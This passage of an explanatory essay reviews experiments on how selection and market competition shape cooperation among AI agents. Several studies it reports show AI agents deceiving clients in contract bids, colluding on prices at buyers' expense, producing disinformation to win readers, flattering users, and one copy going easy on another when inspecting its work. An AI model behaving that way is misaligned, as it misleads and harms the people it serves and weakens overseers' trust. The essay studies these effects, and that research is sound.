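Religions also went through both deliberate and natural selection, since rulers sponsored some creeds and others spread without anyone planning it. But AI systems differ from believers in at least five ways that affect whether cooperation can survive.

Exact copying probably makes moral values slightly more likely to persist. A child can learn to believe in her parents' god and still skip the fasts, so a demanding practice may fade even when the religion spreads, as the moral content of some mind viruses did. Copying preserves a model's weights exactly, and it preserves a prompt unless someone rewrites it. But it preserves an exploitative disposition equally well, and all the copies share the same faults.

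The most favourable difference is that identical copies often deal with one another. If ten copies of a model play the token game and its weights lead one copy to give everything, all ten will, which leaves no free riders. In the earlier example of two mixed groups, the cooperators' share rose from 50% to only 50.2%. It would have risen to 54.5% if one group had been all cooperators and the other all free riders.

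This advantage depends on the level at which selection acts. If rival firms run the same model with different prompts, and each firm imitates the prompts that earn the most, a prompt to exploit the other agents can still spread even though the agents share their weights. Even where copies do cooperate, their cooperation need not extend to people. For example, a model that is lenient when it inspects the work of another instance of itself helps that instance at its employer's expense.

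Transfer of traits between lineages tends to weaken selection for cooperation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this transfer to bacteria picking up antibiotic resistance from very different bacteria. Developers borrow designs from competitors, train models on one another's outputs and merge weights. Religions borrow too, but a convert usually has to adopt a way of life along with a belief, whereas a developer can copy a single useful trait. An agent might acquire the manner of a trustworthy partner without being trustworthy. Borrowing also makes groups more alike, which weakens selection between them. It helps cooperation only if unsuccessful groups copy the rules of successful ones, including rules that restrain their members.

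Deliberate design can do more good or more harm than anything else. A prophet could only preach generosity to his followers, but a developer can train a model to cooperate and test whether it does. Another developer can train a model to exploit the cooperative one. If AI systems increasingly design their successors, their choices will matter too. Boudry and Friederich suspect that such systems would plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection, just as people have taken control of the evolution of crops. Design also weakens the argument from religion, because if agents cooperate as a result of how engineers made them, that may be very good, but it isn't evidence that cooperation wins competitions.

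The speed at which AI systems can change is mostly harmful, because reputations and laws take time to form. Hendrycks imagines AI systems changing hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and Müller and colleagues add that they can pass on what they have learned instead of waiting for lucky mutations. A developer can withdraw a bad model quickly, but only after somebody notices the problem. Speed can also change the relative strength of selection within groups and selection between them. Suppose a company replaces the lowest earner in each team of agents with a copy of the highest earner every hour, but compares whole teams only once a month. Free riders then have about 720 chances to spread inside a team before the team's poor results count against them. The company could also reverse the schedule, comparing teams every hour and leaving their members alone in between, which no one could have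 done with congregations.

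## Cooperation and selfishness in selected populations of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test how selection affects cooperation among AI agents. They put language models into games where an agent must give up some of its own payoff to help another, copy the agents that earn the most, and track cooperation over many generations. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind.

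### Gifts to strangers

Their donor game has twelve agents, all running on the same model, and each starts with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, the software pairs the agents at random. One agent in each pair decides how much to give, and the other receives twice that amount. The agents take turns as donor, and former partners never meet again, so no agent can return a gift to the giver. Everyone would end with 10 units if no one gave anything, but with an average of 30,720 if every donor gave everything, because the group's wealth would double in nearly every round.

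The six richest agents survive. Six new agents receive the survivors' strategies and scores, with instructions to modify those strategies into their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the whole experiment five times with each of three models.

Giving can pay in this game only through reputation. Before deciding, a donor sees how much its partner last gave, how much the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps. In the standard theory, donors who help only those with a good record can hold off free riders if

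chance of knowing a partner's record × benefit to the recipient > cost to the donor

Here the recipient gains twice what the donor gives up, so the chance has to exceed one half. Even then, donors who give to everybody do as well as careful donors while free riders are rare, and once these indiscriminate donors are common, free riders can return. A longer record helps because it lets a donor tell a justified refusal from a stingy one.

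Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, while those on GPT-4o became less generous. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open by giving 40% of its units, and one in the tenth generation planned to give 62%. A similar pair of GPT-4o agents planned to open with 20% and 6%. Groups on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed weak gains at best, and several improved for a while before cooperation collapsed. An option to punish partners helped the Claude groups but made the Gemini groups poorer, because they used it in 14% of encounters.

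Cooperation rose sharply in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, the first generation gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average, and in the other two it gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group's initial cooperation has to be above some threshold for this rise to happen. Five runs are too few to establish that, but they show that the same model under the same rules can reach very different levels of cooperation.

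Each run also had only one group, so Price's between-group term was absent and the successful Claude groups never competed with the failed ones. If they had, and agents had copied the richer groups, cooperation would probably have spread to all five groups.

### Selection or rewriting?

Generosity could rise over ten generations even if it never helped any agent survive. Suppose the twelve agents give 50% on average, and so do the six that survive, so selection has not changed the average. If the model tends to make any advice a little kinder when it rewrites it, the six newcomers might give 56%, which raises the new average to 53%. After nine such handovers, the average would be 77%.

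Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility themselves. In the best run for each model, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The evidence for selection is weaker. The more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of the Claude run, about as many as expected if generosity made no difference, and in two generations of the GPT-4o run. Separating the two causes requires a comparison in which survival doesn't depend on earnings, which Pilgrim and colleagues later included in their own experiment.

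Reputation affected how much cooperation grew. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only one step of the record, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and stopped growing among Gemini agents. But this doesn't show why reputation mattered, since a longer record could help generous agents survive or simply give all the agents more examples of generosity to follow.

The opposite outcomes for Claude and GPT-4o are therefore better evidence about the two models' habits than about selection. Those habits also don't hold in every game. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network, using strategies that evolved over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in English, French and Hindi, although its stability depended on the language and the shape of the network.

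### Partners who meet a thousand times

Richard Willis and colleagues introduced another design in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), which avoids the rewriting problem by fixing the strategies in advance. A model writes strategies for the prisoner's dilemma under instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and then turns each strategy into a computer program. Selection can change how common the three attitudes are, but not the programs themselves.

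Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each pair of players plays 1,000 rounds. In each round, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If a program always defects, and its partner cooperates in the first round but retaliates in every later one, the program gets 5 points and then 1 per round, for a total of 1,004. Two programs that always cooperate get 3,000 each.

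Twelve agents then compete. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be copied, and each copy replaces another agent. This continues until all twelve have the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar ran the process 500 times for each model with each of three prompt styles. In some versions, one move in ten was the opposite of what the player intended. The table gives the range across the twelve combinations of model and prompt, next to the figure expected by chance.

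| Starting population | Mistaken moves | Runs that ended all aggressive | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | None | 2–27% | 33% |
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 10% | 14–40% | 33% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | None | 12–65% | 67% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 10% | 52–77% | 67% |

When no agents made mistakes, aggressive agents did worse than chance in every case, even when they began as a large majority. Mistakes removed most of this disadvantage, because agents that retaliate also do so after accidents. The 77% figure is only 10 points above what chance would give a group that starts with two thirds of the population.

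Cooperative agents were the most common winners in ten of the twelve combinations in the first row. This count exaggerates their advantage over neutral agents, because neutral agents cooperated almost as reliably and many of the contests between the two were nearly even. The label "aggressive" can also mislead, because agents with that label may still cooperate. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticized and revised its own strategies, the share of runs that ended all aggressive rose from 2% to 23%. But its revised aggressive programs earned 2.43 points a round against one another, far more than the 1 point they would have earned by always defecting.

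*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applies the same test to models from four Chinese companies. This time a single outside model turned all the strategies into programs, so differences in coding skill could not affect the comparison. With the plainest prompt and a balanced start, aggressive agents took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average across the four models was 5%, the same as for the Western models. Qwen3-Max wrote the most ruthless aggressive strategies, which never cooperated and earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones.

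Long matches with one identifiable partner therefore seem to favour cooperation across a wide range of models. This supports Beren's argument that honesty can benefit the honest party when the same parties keep dealing with each other. The finding provides little evidence about encounters between strangers, or about large groups in which nobody can tell who cheated.

### Groups of four and groups of sixty-four

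Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took up the harder case in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Their example is AI assistants that share an online service with limited capacity. Each assistant can take as much as possible for its user or hold back so that the service stays fast for everyone. The assistants don't know who the others are and can't negotiate.

The team asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies under either collective instructions, which used words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", or selfish ones, which used words such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested". Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games, then turned them into programs. A typical collective program from Claude cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating if at least half of the others did. A typical selfish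 program from GPT defects unless most of the others have cooperated for at least two rounds in a row, and always defects in the last round.

All three games last 20 rounds, and players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 unit or gives it to a fund that doubles it and shares it equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone gains 2 units if at least half of the group contributes 1. In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows, but nothing is left if everyone harvests heavily in the first round.

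The team then simulated 512 users, each with a model and a collective or selfish instruction. After playing four games in randomly formed groups, each user compared scores with one other user and might copy that user's model and instruction. The chance of copying followed the formula from the restaurant experiment described earlier. Users also occasionally switched at random. The team ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run. Welfare is the group's total earnings on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

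| Game | Group size | Users with collective instructions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Large groups did badly in every game. Even the 23% in the collective-risk game is no achievement, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed would score 24%. (The worst possible result there is for contributions to fall just short of the threshold, which wastes them.)

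Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. When groups are small, some will by chance consist entirely of users with collective instructions. If these groups earn much more than the others, their gains can make up for the losses that such users suffer in mixed groups.

This can't work for agents that always give. With random grouping, the average cooperator's group has a higher share of cooperators than the average free rider's group, because the share includes the cooperator itself. The gap is one divided by the group size, or 25 percentage points in groups of four and under 2 points in groups of 64. By the rule from the two-group example, cooperators gain only if the gap exceeds the cost divided by the benefit. That ratio is one half in this public goods game, so agents that always give would lose even in groups of four.

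Agents that give only while others do can succeed where unconditional givers fail. Suppose a conditional cooperator gives in the first round, then gives in each later round only if all three other agents gave in the previous one. The table compares its earnings over 20 rounds with those of an agent that never gives.

| Conditional cooperators among the other three | Conditional cooperator earns | Agent that never gives earns |
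|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 21 |
| 3 | 40 | 21.5 |

The conditional cooperator loses a little in the first round in a mixed group and then stops giving, but in a group of its own kind it earns almost twice as much as a free rider could. If half the population are conditional cooperators, they average 22.6 and the others 20.8. But in groups of 64, a conditional cooperator needs 63 partners of its own kind to keep cooperation going. Even if nine in ten users were conditional cooperators, it would be in such a group only about once in 760 games.

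A more forgiving rule doesn't solve the problem. If agents keep giving as long as half of the group does, one more free rider in a group of 64 will rarely end the cooperation, so it can keep benefiting from what the others give. In a group of four, an extra free rider is much more likely to end the cooperation and lose those benefits.

Larger groups also lowered a player's return on her own contribution in the public goods game. The fund always doubled contributions, so a player in a group of four got back half of each unit she gave, while a player in a group of 64 got back about 3%. The experiment can't show how much of the collapse came from this lower return and how much from the lack of all-cooperative groups. A test that kept the return at one half in both group sizes would help separate the two effects.

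### How strong was the selection?

Willis and colleagues checked whether their results depended on two design choices. The first was the number of games that users played before comparing scores. They expected fewer games to help cooperators, because lucky groupings would then have more influence on who got copied. But when they raised the number from 4 to 16, the share of users with collective instructions in the public goods game stayed at 40% for groups of four and fell only from 11% to 10% for groups of 64. This suggests that cooperators in small groups survived because of their average earnings rather than lucky runs.

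The second choice was the strength of selection, which was mild in the main experiment. Scores ran from 0 to 1, so even a user with the lowest possible score who met one with the highest had only a 73% chance of copying them. The team also tried selection a quarter as strong and four times as strong. The results for the public goods game were as follows.

| Strength of selection | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
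|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% | 71% | 23% | 19% |
| 1 | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| 4 | 18% | 49% | 4% | 1% |

If earnings had no influence, about half of the users would have collective instructions, because random switching favours neither kind. The 40% in groups of four is therefore a sign that selection still worked against collective instructions, although small groups slowed their loss in this game. Under stronger selection, the share fell to 18%.

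The common-pool game complicates this. Under the strongest selection, only 12% of users in groups of four still had collective instructions, yet welfare reached 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini with a selfish instruction, and in small groups Gemini's selfish programs harvested little enough to keep the stock healthy. By contrast, a group of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's collective programs achieved only about half of the possible welfare. That test involved no selection, so the low welfare was due to the programs themselves.

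Group size can also affect language models' behavior for other reasons. Flint et al. (2026) report in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction among models can magnify their biases or overturn their individual preferences, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to the number of agents. A firm that tests four agents together may therefore learn little about how sixty-four will behave.

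### Trained habits under selection

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the habits that models bring to such games. In the game, six players each start with 40 units and may contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have kept. The fair share is 20 units.

Four of the five models contributed even when the chance of a catastrophe was zero and contributing helped nobody. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave almost exactly 20 units at every level of risk. Yet several models answered correctly when asked separately whether contributing was worthwhile. They seem to have learned to do their share in similar situations, whatever is at stake.

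A single instruction could remove much of this habit. Adding to the prompt that only the player's own payoff mattered cut Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. Grok 4.20 still contributed 36.7. A good habit from training is therefore a weak safeguard if users compete by rewriting prompts, because the habit can disappear without any change to the model.

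Huynh and colleagues then used the models' earnings in mixed groups to work out which model would spread if agents copied the better earners. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute for nine rounds and then stop. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups running on a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which gave its exact fair share.

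Within a single group, selection favours the lowest contributor, as in the earlier two-group example. In a larger population, an agent also competes with agents in other groups, and members of a group that avoids catastrophe end up with more. The advantage shifted to fairer agents in populations of only seven or eight. They did not win under all conditions, since Qwen still won at low risk and the winner could change when the researchers weakened selection or removed one of the models.

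Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues that comes closest to testing group selection directly. Prompts that evolved under selection among individuals collapsed into defection, while selection between groups kept them prosocial. Together with the results for small groups, this supports the arithmetic in the argument from religion. The Price equation can apply to language models as it does to believers, provided that someone or something makes groups of models compete.

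### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Human societies also sustain cooperation with institutions that don't need competing groups. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four such institutions across the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and two other dilemmas. The six models they tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They prompted each model to maximize its own points.

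With repetition, players face the same partners again and remember past moves. With reputation, partners change every round, but each player sees its partners' recent record. A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of any player who lets it. For example, it might cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does. A contract transfers points between players depending on what they do.

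A contract can remove the incentive to cheat. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing. Suppose both players accept a contract that requires a lone defector to pay its partner 2. The defector then ends with 1 and its partner with 2. Cooperating now always brings 2, and defecting always brings 1, whatever the other player does.

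The players proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The researchers then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. The table shows average earnings on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate.

| Institution | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
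| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection made outcomes slightly worse without an institution and much better with repetition, mediators or contracts. The models' strategies stayed the same during selection, so changes in strategy can't explain the result. But the test began with only six models and three trials of each match-up, and no new kind of cheat could enter.

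Without an institution, five of the models almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and selection drove it out. Generosity may not explain all of that cooperation. According to Tewolde and colleagues, GPT-4o sometimes recognized that one action was best and then picked at random to stay unpredictable.

In the public goods game with contracts, selection removed GPT-4o, the Qwen model and the reasoning version of Gemini, leaving Claude, GPT-5.2 and the other Gemini. Qwen was the second-best earner at the start, but its relative performance fell sharply as the population changed, so a model's success in a mixed population was a poor guide to whether it would last. Across the contract games, Claude's relative performance improved. It was sometimes too generous at first, but this mattered less once models that occasionally defected had become rare.

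In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to earn points for themselves, so the survivors did not need to care about one another. This is the cooperation without values that Beren thought possible. Such agents would presumably stop cooperating if the contract lapsed. They might also cooperate at the expense of outsiders. Tewolde and colleagues, as well as Vallinder and Hughes, warn that agents with these skills could collude, for instance to fix prices.

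Reputation had the weakest effect, which complicates the comparison with religion because much of the evidence about costly commitments concerns reputation. Apart from the two versions of Gemini, the models defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and one other game. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good reputation didn't bring the reward that the theory requires. Information about partners' partners made the results worse, although it had helped in the donor game. The two studies used different models, and before play began, agents in the donor game had to write a strategy for using the record, which might explain some of the difference.

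### Societies that run for two weeks

All of these games are very simple. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed agents for 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 locations, live news and weather, and over 120 tools. Agents could send messages, hug or punch one another, file complaints at a police station, and vote on rules at a town hall, where a proposal needed 70% support to pass. Agents that failed to maintain their resources gradually lost the ability to act.

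The researchers ran five towns with the same roles and rules. Four used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed these models. The results ranged from stable government by deliberation to the death of the whole population. According to Fortune (2026), the Claude town was largely stable and had no crime, while the Grok town had 183 crimes and died out within four days.

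The towns did not compete with one another, so Claude did not win a contest. The experiment also had no rule for copying successful agents into the next generation, so it lacked the heredity that Lewontin's conditions require in addition to survival. A death in one of these towns need not mean that an agent lost a struggle, since Emergence AI's own account of the platform, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, lists voluntary self-termination among the behaviours that emerged.

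Each kind of town was also run only once. Cooperation rose sharply in three of five identical Claude groups in the donor game, so a single run could easily give the wrong impression of a model. The difference between no crimes and 183 is large enough that the models' habits probably contributed, but another run of the Grok town might have lasted longer.

Akkil and colleagues found that agents in the mixed town behaved differently from agents running on the same model in a town of their own. A disposition that depends on which other agents are present is hard to select for, because copying an agent into a new population may not reproduce the behaviour that made it successful.

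### Which human supports were present?

According to a review by Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna, summarized in *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026), people cooperate more easily when others see a defection and it has consequences. Religious groups met both conditions. They also competed with other groups for members, and people could often decide whom to join or trust. The experiments only partly include these features.

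| Experiment | Do groups compete? | What agents know about partners | Can agents choose partners? | What spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | No | A chain of up to three past gifts | No | Generosity with Claude, stinginess with GPT-4o |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | No | Everything the current partner has done | No | Mostly cooperative and neutral strategies, unless mistakes were common |
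| Willis and colleagues, groups of 4 | Yes, indirectly | How many others cooperated | No | A mixture |
| Willis and colleagues, groups of 64 | Hardly | How many others cooperated | No | Selfish instructions |
| Huynh and colleagues, one group | No | Everyone's contributions | No | The lowest contributor |
| Huynh and colleagues, many groups | Yes, indirectly | Everyone's contributions | No | The fair-share model, at moderate and high risk |
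| Tewolde and colleagues, repetition | No | The last three rounds | No | Models that cooperate with cooperators |

Selfishness prevailed most clearly where agents had the least information and the largest groups. In groups of 64, an agent could see that some of the others had defected but not which ones, so its only way to punish them was to defect too, which hurt everyone. Members of a congregation of 64, by contrast, would know who had stopped coming. This difference is a reason not to treat the collapse to 4% as a forecast for every large population of agents, though it may be a fair forecast for anonymous ones.

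The column on choice of partner has the same entry throughout because no agent could leave a group or pick its next partner, although a donor could give nothing and an agent could turn down a contract. In earlier evidence, this choice made a large difference. In Ao and Wu's model, selection against cooperative people stopped once people could refuse partners. The students who gave up part of their earnings did better because they found others willing to do the same. Agents that could choose their partners might form something like the all-cooperative groups that random grouping almost never produces at a size of 64. They might also shut out newcomers or find partners who are easy to exploit.

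## What markets and users select for

Agents couldn't pick their partners in any of those experiments, but buyers in a market can. They hire the AI systems they like and drop the others, and developers make more of whatever sells. That could favour honest agents, since few people want to hire a cheat, but buyers can reward only what they can see and are willing to pay for. Someone who pays an AI agent to translate a contract into a language she can't read will notice the price, the speed and perhaps the polite tone of its messages, but she may never find out if it leaves out a difficult clause. Competition for her business will make translations cheaper and faster, but more accurate only if accuracy happens to come with something she notices.

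### Paying for short answers

Pilgrim and colleagues built a small market to see what competition does to qualities that nobody pays for. In each of 25 rounds, twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the same arithmetic question, typically the product of two five-digit numbers minus the product of two others. The agents differed only in their system prompts, which began as variations on a plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

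One market fined an agent 500 for each wrong answer. The other didn't penalize mistakes but charged an agent 1 for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors, and Claude wrote a variation on that survivor's prompt for a new agent. The agents didn't know how the market paid them and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't plan around the rules.

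At first, an average agent in either market would go bankrupt within five rounds. One with the average first-round accuracy lost about 215 a round in the first market, and one that wrote answers of average length lost about 209 in the second. To avoid losing money, an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time in the first market, or write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with a neutral condition without money.

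| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, which charged for length, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. This happened because a model that works through a long multiplication step by step writes more and is right more often. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and length was 0.82. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. They share a mechanism, so selection on one also changes the other. Breeding dairy cows for higher milk yields, for instance, also made them less fertile. The surviving prompts in the second market included lines such as "You are a silent calculator".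 In eight of its ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single one of the original twenty.

In the neutral condition, the software replaced two random agents each round with variations on randomly chosen prompts. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, perhaps because Claude tends to elaborate prompts when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, this rise could be chance. If it was real, rewriting alone would account for about half of the improvement in the market that fined mistakes, and selection for the other 27 points. In the market that charged for length, selection would have counteracted the effect of rewriting, so its own effect would be larger than the fall from 37% to 10%. Vallinder and Hughes's donor game had no such neutral condition.

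Real buyers often care about both cost and mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't run a market that charged agents for both, but their figures allow a rough estimate of which agents it would favour. Suppose a careful agent is right 94% of the time and writes 443 tokens per answer, while a hasty one is right 10% of the time and writes 160. If each token costs the agent 1 unit, the careful agent pays 283 more per answer. If the buyer checks every answer and fines each mistake 500 units, the hasty agent pays 420 more in fines on average. The careful agent therefore does better only if the buyer checks more than about two thirds of the answers (283 ÷ 420). A buyer who checks half of them will end up with hasty agents, even though she fines every mistake she finds. A higher fine would let her check less often.

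The agents never traded or talked with one another, so the experiment can't show directly how selection would change the way they treat others. It also used a single model. But the results suggest that a value like honesty could spread or disappear because of some other trait that buyers pay for. Pilgrim and colleagues point to research in which models trained to write insecure code became harmful in unrelated ways, a link few people would have guessed.

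### Winning customers, votes and attention

Buyers respond to persuasion, and a pitch can become more persuasive by becoming less true. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each message, and twenty simulated readers, each played by GPT-4o mini with a different personality, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. The table reports results for a second method, in which the model also learned to predict what the readers thought of both versions. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content.

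| Setting | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Type of falsehood | Messages with it before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
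| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Other harms increased too. Populist rhetoric rose by 2 to 3 percentage points in the campaign statements, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour rose slightly in the social media posts. The models misled readers despite instructions to stick to the truth. One pitch for a smartwatch case promised "soft and flexible silicone material" when the product description didn't mention silicone.

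The largest figure in the paper's summary, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, so more than 95% of its posts still contained none. The summary also pairs some gains and harms that came from different models or training methods, which makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often after training but were hardly more popular, so at least some of the false claims probably won no customers.

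El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change might come from training of any kind, much as accuracy drifted upward in Pilgrim's neutral condition. The use of simulated readers is a smaller concern, at least for sales. When real people compared pairs of Llama's product pitches, they preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly the rate among the simulated readers.

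### Winning contracts and raising prices

A client who hires a contractor may wait months to learn whether the contractor's promises were true. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real skills, costs and limits. A client played by GPT-4o read only what the bidders said and chose a winner, while a second GPT-4o agent compared their statements with the profiles. After a session, a bidder reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

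Even before any rewriting, and without permission to lie, the six models tested as bidders said something false in 84% to 94% of sessions. After rewriting, the range was 90% to 98%. Falsehoods also became more frequent within conversations, rising from 64% to 78% of GPT-5's turns. The models' win rates rose from between 2% and 10% before rewriting to between 20% and 48% after. Since the bidders were already lying in most sessions, much of this improvement may have come from more convincing lies or from better pitches.

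Ying and colleagues also steered some agents towards honesty when they rewrote their instructions. These agents often won, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest. But they still deceived in about 40% of their turns, and two of the models made more than five false claims per session, more than agents given no guidance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a truthful bidder would do. It is better evidence that deception transfers easily. When the researchers tried strategies from one scenario in nine others, Qwen won every contest with the deceptive strategy and 67% with the "honest" one. A false claim of long experience can win a contract in any industry because, unlike an honest pitch, it doesn't depend on the bidder's actual strengths matching the job.

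Ying and colleagues call deception evolutionarily stable, which usually means that a few agents behaving differently could not displace it. They didn't test this, for example by placing a few honest bidders in a population of liars. The client in their simulation also couldn't check a bidder's claims or remember who had let it down, and they acknowledge that the simulation may not capture the effects of long-term reputation. The same lies could lose contracts if clients told each other which bidders had deceived them.

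Sellers can also profit by competing less with each other. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two GPT-5.2 agents set prices for rival products over 30 periods. The agents could see each other's prices but could not communicate. Both followed the same additional instructions, which another model rewrote three times to increase their combined profit, using results from four simulated markets.

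Even before the first rewriting, the agents set prices above the competitive level. The new instructions made prices steadier and brought each seller's profit closer to what it would earn under a monopoly, although total profit did not rise significantly. They advised a seller to keep a steady discount relative to its rival and to follow the rival's price increases. Agents using these instructions behaved much the same in four unfamiliar markets. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier found that two differently worded prompts led GPT-4 sellers to set markedly different prices. Firms that copy the most profitable prompt could therefore unintentionally end up with agents that collude.

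Collusion is cooperation among sellers at buyers' expense. Suppose 100 customers buy from the cheaper of two sellers and divide equally if the prices match, and each item costs 1 to make. If both sellers charge 2, each makes a profit of 50. If both charge 3, each makes 100. One of them could then cut its price to 2.90, take all the customers and make 190, so keeping the price at 3 requires each seller to pass up a gain for the other's benefit. That disposition is prosocial but parochial, because the customers together pay 100 more than they would at a price of 2. A researcher who measured only how well the sellers cooperated would count the collusion as a success.

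Of these four experiments, only Pilgrim and colleagues' involves selection across a population, with some agents disappearing and others leaving copies. El and Zou trained one model at a time by choosing among its messages. Each of Ying's bidders revised its own instructions, and Tian's two sellers shared instructions that another model revised. Experiments on adaptation like these three can show what an agent will discover when it tries to win, but not whether its discovery would spread through a market. Adaptation and selection can reinforce each other, though. If one firm's agent learns to exaggerate and wins business from its rivals, other firms have a reason to copy it.

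### The update that users liked

Buyers can favour a harmful trait they enjoy, even when they see it clearly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter people and agree with them too readily. They gave eleven models descriptions of personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases, the models said the writer was not at fault.

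The researchers then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's response to it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. People who received a flattering response were more convinced they were right than those who received a more balanced one. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by 28% in the imagined conflict and 10% in the real one. Yet they rated the flattering AI's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. If developers copy what users prefer, flattery will spread, and part of the harm will fall on people who never used the product, such as a friend who doesn't get an apology.

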